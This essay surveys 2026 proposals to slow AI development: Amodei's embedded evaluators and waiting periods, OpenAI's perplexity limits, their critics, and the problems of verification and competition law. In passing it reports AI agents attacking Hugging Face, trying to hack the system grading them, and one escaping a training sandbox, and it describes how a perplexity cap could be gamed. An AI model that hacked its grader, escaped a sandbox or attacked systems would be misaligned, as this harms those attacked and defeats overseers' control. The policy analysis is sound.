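In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about slowing AI development, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The letter asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group takes pacing to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide.

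Daniel Eth, who co-wrote Forethought's estimate of the returns to software research, used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing. In his comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine, or at least not one that the driver can't switch off. Another commenter liked the general idea but didn't know how anyone would measure the speed limit. The letter itself mostly asked for tools, so people could sign it without agreeing on how much to slow down.

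OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, and METR published an investigation on 26 August. The economic damage was minimal, but the agents had also tried to hack the system that was grading them. In September another OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it responded by pausing the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". The pause was evidently fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Still, it shows that a frontier company can stop by itself when something has plainly gone wrong. Under the later proposals, companies would slow down before that happens, which is harder to justify to investors.

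### Amodei's three steps

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack made him worry that in 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said that Anthropic had had less severe incidents of its own, and that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

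Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because safety researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for waiting to slow down until there is something to study, and it also means that the value of a slowdown depends on the safety work companies do during it.

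His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

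Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is useful but flattering to Anthropic, because American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, whereas Anthropic decides what its evaluators see. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that AI safety experts heavily criticised Anthropic for the limits it placed on METR this autumn. The limit most damaging to Amodei's argument was that METR couldn't check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That information would help show whether Anthropic was using extra time as he recommends.

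### Five principles and a 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel that outlines American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and pacing the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Covering internal use matters for RSI because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

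Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's view that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. These positions are evidence against the accusation that Anthropic only wants rules that suit it, since a company trying to limit its obligations would normally ask for the opposite.

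For the speed limit, Amodei suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater abilities before they use it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

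Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that after RSI takes off, people have six more generations of Claude before they can no longer stop it. If all progress ceased during each wait, the total delay would be

6 × 14 = 84 days

By the same calculation, the waits Amodei proposes for the law would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström says six generations may be a gross overestimate, so he expects the real delay to be shorter.

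Another reason to expect a shorter delay is that a company's researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last. During a 14-day wait, researchers would do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, so they would lose only about 2.3 days. Over six generations, Anthropic would lose 14 days instead of 84. If the wait for each model were 60 days, it would lose 60 days in total, and if it were 90 days, it would lose 90.

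Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reaches similar figures with a much more detailed model.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, Häggström's main point still holds, and if anything he is too kind to Anthropic. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique, which seems the best argument for the wait. If Congress is going to require a wait of 60 days or more, it would help to know whether a company can keep a new model out of some research while using it for other work. An engineer who asks the new model to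 fix a slow piece of training code is probably improving future models. It is less clear how to treat an alignment researcher whose work also makes the next model more useful.

Anthropic's other voluntary step was to delay a training run. Amodei says the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic wasn't responding to a security incident and would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

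In Lifland's model, however, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and some of it will presumably make the postponed run more efficient. The delay might still be worthwhile if it makes the weights harder to steal, since a theft could wipe out a lead of several months. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators with access to the company's earlier training schedule could settle the question.

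### Should one company stop anyway?

Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have replied in its defence.

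RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates Anthropic's reasoning with hypothetical numbers. In this example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if another company does. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

But stopping might also persuade others to slow down. Call the chance of that q, and suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Anthropic should then stop if

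0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which means q has to be more than about 57 percent. That is a lot to expect of one company's example. If rivals' chance of success is 75 percent instead of 60, though, q only has to be above 25 percent. So the case against stopping depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, and its executives are badly placed to judge this impartially. They also have a great deal of money at stake.

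### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's proposal began in November, when Pachocki published data on how well the company's models predict text and suggested that companies use the data to set common limits. Kahn thinks Pachocki was at least partly reacting to news that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model. Researchers had also just read METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before.

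The measure is called perplexity. A language model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and the passage has N of them, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

Suppose a model gives the right answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three successive points. Its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that gave every right answer a probability of 1 would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss.

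The measure has kept working while models have outgrown many ordinary benchmarks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on some of its own code that it kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

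*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures OpenAI published give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a given limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

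Altman and Brockman turned this into company policy on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's sequel. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives their reasons for limiting smarter AI and for continuing to build it, such as scientific discovery and defence against cyberattacks. Downes (2026), under the same title, quotes the two principles, which are that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They expect the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

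Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks this amounts to having no limits. He has a point, because OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. It does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible test, but Pachocki had written in September that monitoring was becoming less reliable. OpenAI could have said how much less reliable monitoring could become before the company would stop.

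Perplexity is also hard to use for a limit set "relative to people". Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, even when they were far worse at most useful work, so a perplexity score doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability. Someone would have to work out separately which scores go with which abilities, and update the answer as training methods changed.

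### Kaplan's reply and the problem of gaming

Anthropic answered within days. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He wrote that AI companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he thinks basing a limit on loss has drawbacks, partly because companies could use the time to find better ways to train their models.

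Loss is measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or behaving well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models as equals. If the capability measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Kaplan uses in his analysis, a 22-point gain would normally take about 29 times as much effective compute, by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion.

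Lorica reports that Anthropic also thinks such a limit would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model trained with rewards can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't want. This behaviour worries researchers, and the agents that tried to hack their grader in the Hugging Face incident are an example of it.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. It compares open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and finds that they still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). A cap could therefore at most halve the speed of progress. If that also held for closed models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a company now improving twice as fast as a year ago would return to roughly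 last year's pace. Companies might also find better methods of reinforcement learning once it was the only route left to them.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat a cap on how good a model's perplexity score may be. The company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would then give the first Z in the test passage a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity would be infinite, a score bad enough to meet any cap. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company could try subtler ones. It might also change its training methods for good reasons that happen to make its score worse.

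They still think a perplexity limit would be useful if a reasonable third party enforced it. They would accept an imperfect standard now and improve it as companies found ways around it. That seems more practical than waiting for a perfect measure, as long as governments don't treat the limit as a complete solution.

### The White House accord and the hotline

Governments have offered less than the companies have asked of them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, sets out four layers of control for advanced AI but has no legal force. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A signatory that refused to admit evaluators would embarrass itself but wouldn't break any law. Signatories have some reason to cooperate, since the government showed in June that it could use an export control order to force Anthropic to withdraw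 a model in an evening. But such an order is a crude substitute for a rule that sets out companies' obligations in advance.

In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House also announced an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, Chinese officials might well think that the US government had attacked them. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, if they believed it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. They kept building missiles afterward, and the hotline with China doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

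Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a far more ambitious plan. The US and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict research they considered dangerous, while people kept access to current, safe AI. Much of the proposal concerns verification because the two governments don't trust each other.

### Verification, competition law and the gain from defecting

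| Offer | Who it binds | How others can check | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional pause | Nobody until others join | Systems that don't exist yet | Rules that nobody has written |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Evaluators' reports, which Anthropic can edit | A decision by Anthropic |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Mainly through the evaluators | A decision by Anthropic |
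| 60–90-day wait | Nobody until it becomes law | Evaluators and a government agency | A change in the law |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody until companies agree | OpenAI names no checker | Better safeguards, which would raise each limit |
| White House accord | Signatories, voluntarily | No legal means of enforcement | A signatory's decision to ignore it |

Anthropic pointed out in June that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the chips it uses also have innocent purposes. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to serve customers. Anthropic also cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can verify a difficult agreement. Under that treaty, Soviet inspectors lived near a missile plant in Utah and American inspectors lived near one in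 Votkinsk, and both groups checked what left the plants.

A waiting period is even harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know which model did which research. The records probably exist, since companies log what their agents do. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, and METR's team there was equivalent to two and a half people. So evaluators would have to use AI to search the logs, and they would need to be sure it wasn't missing or hiding anything. They would also need permission to publish their findings.

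Competition law is a less obvious obstacle. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to hold back better products could look like one. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies would say that they were delaying a dangerous technology rather than a remedy, but that might not be enough, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that price competition would lead engineers to do unsafe work.

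Congress could solve this by exempting safety agreements or by imposing the same limits on everyone. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection when they join government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could adopt individually, which would reduce the legal risk. But a company that limits itself without any understanding with its competitors lacks the assurance it most wants, that they will do the same.

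The gain from breaking an agreement depends on how quickly others notice. Suppose several companies stop for six months and one secretly continues. If capability doubles every four months, the cheater ends up 2.8 times as capable as the rest, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. If the others detect the cheating within one month and start again, those advantages shrink to 1.2 times and 2 times. Faster AI progress therefore makes an agreement more valuable and much harder to keep.

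Cheating on a cap on new models can also become more tempting the longer companies obey it. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies could still discover better ways to train models, and one that broke the agreement could apply all the accumulated discoveries at once. Thieves could also steal the discoveries before then. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods too. This would reduce the temptation, but inspectors would have to look for small experiments as well as enormous training runs.

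The same problem arises between countries. If American companies spread one year of progress over two, Chinese developers who kept their current pace would gain a year on them. Amodei estimates that the American lead is usually 6 to 12 months, so even the smallest delay he hopes for could erase it, unless export controls also slowed China down. He still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

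Lifland thinks people need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligence safe, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He proposes that the US pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing the race. Chinese leaders would first have to believe that the American pause was real, which could be hard to establish when Anthropic still limits what even METR can examine and publish.
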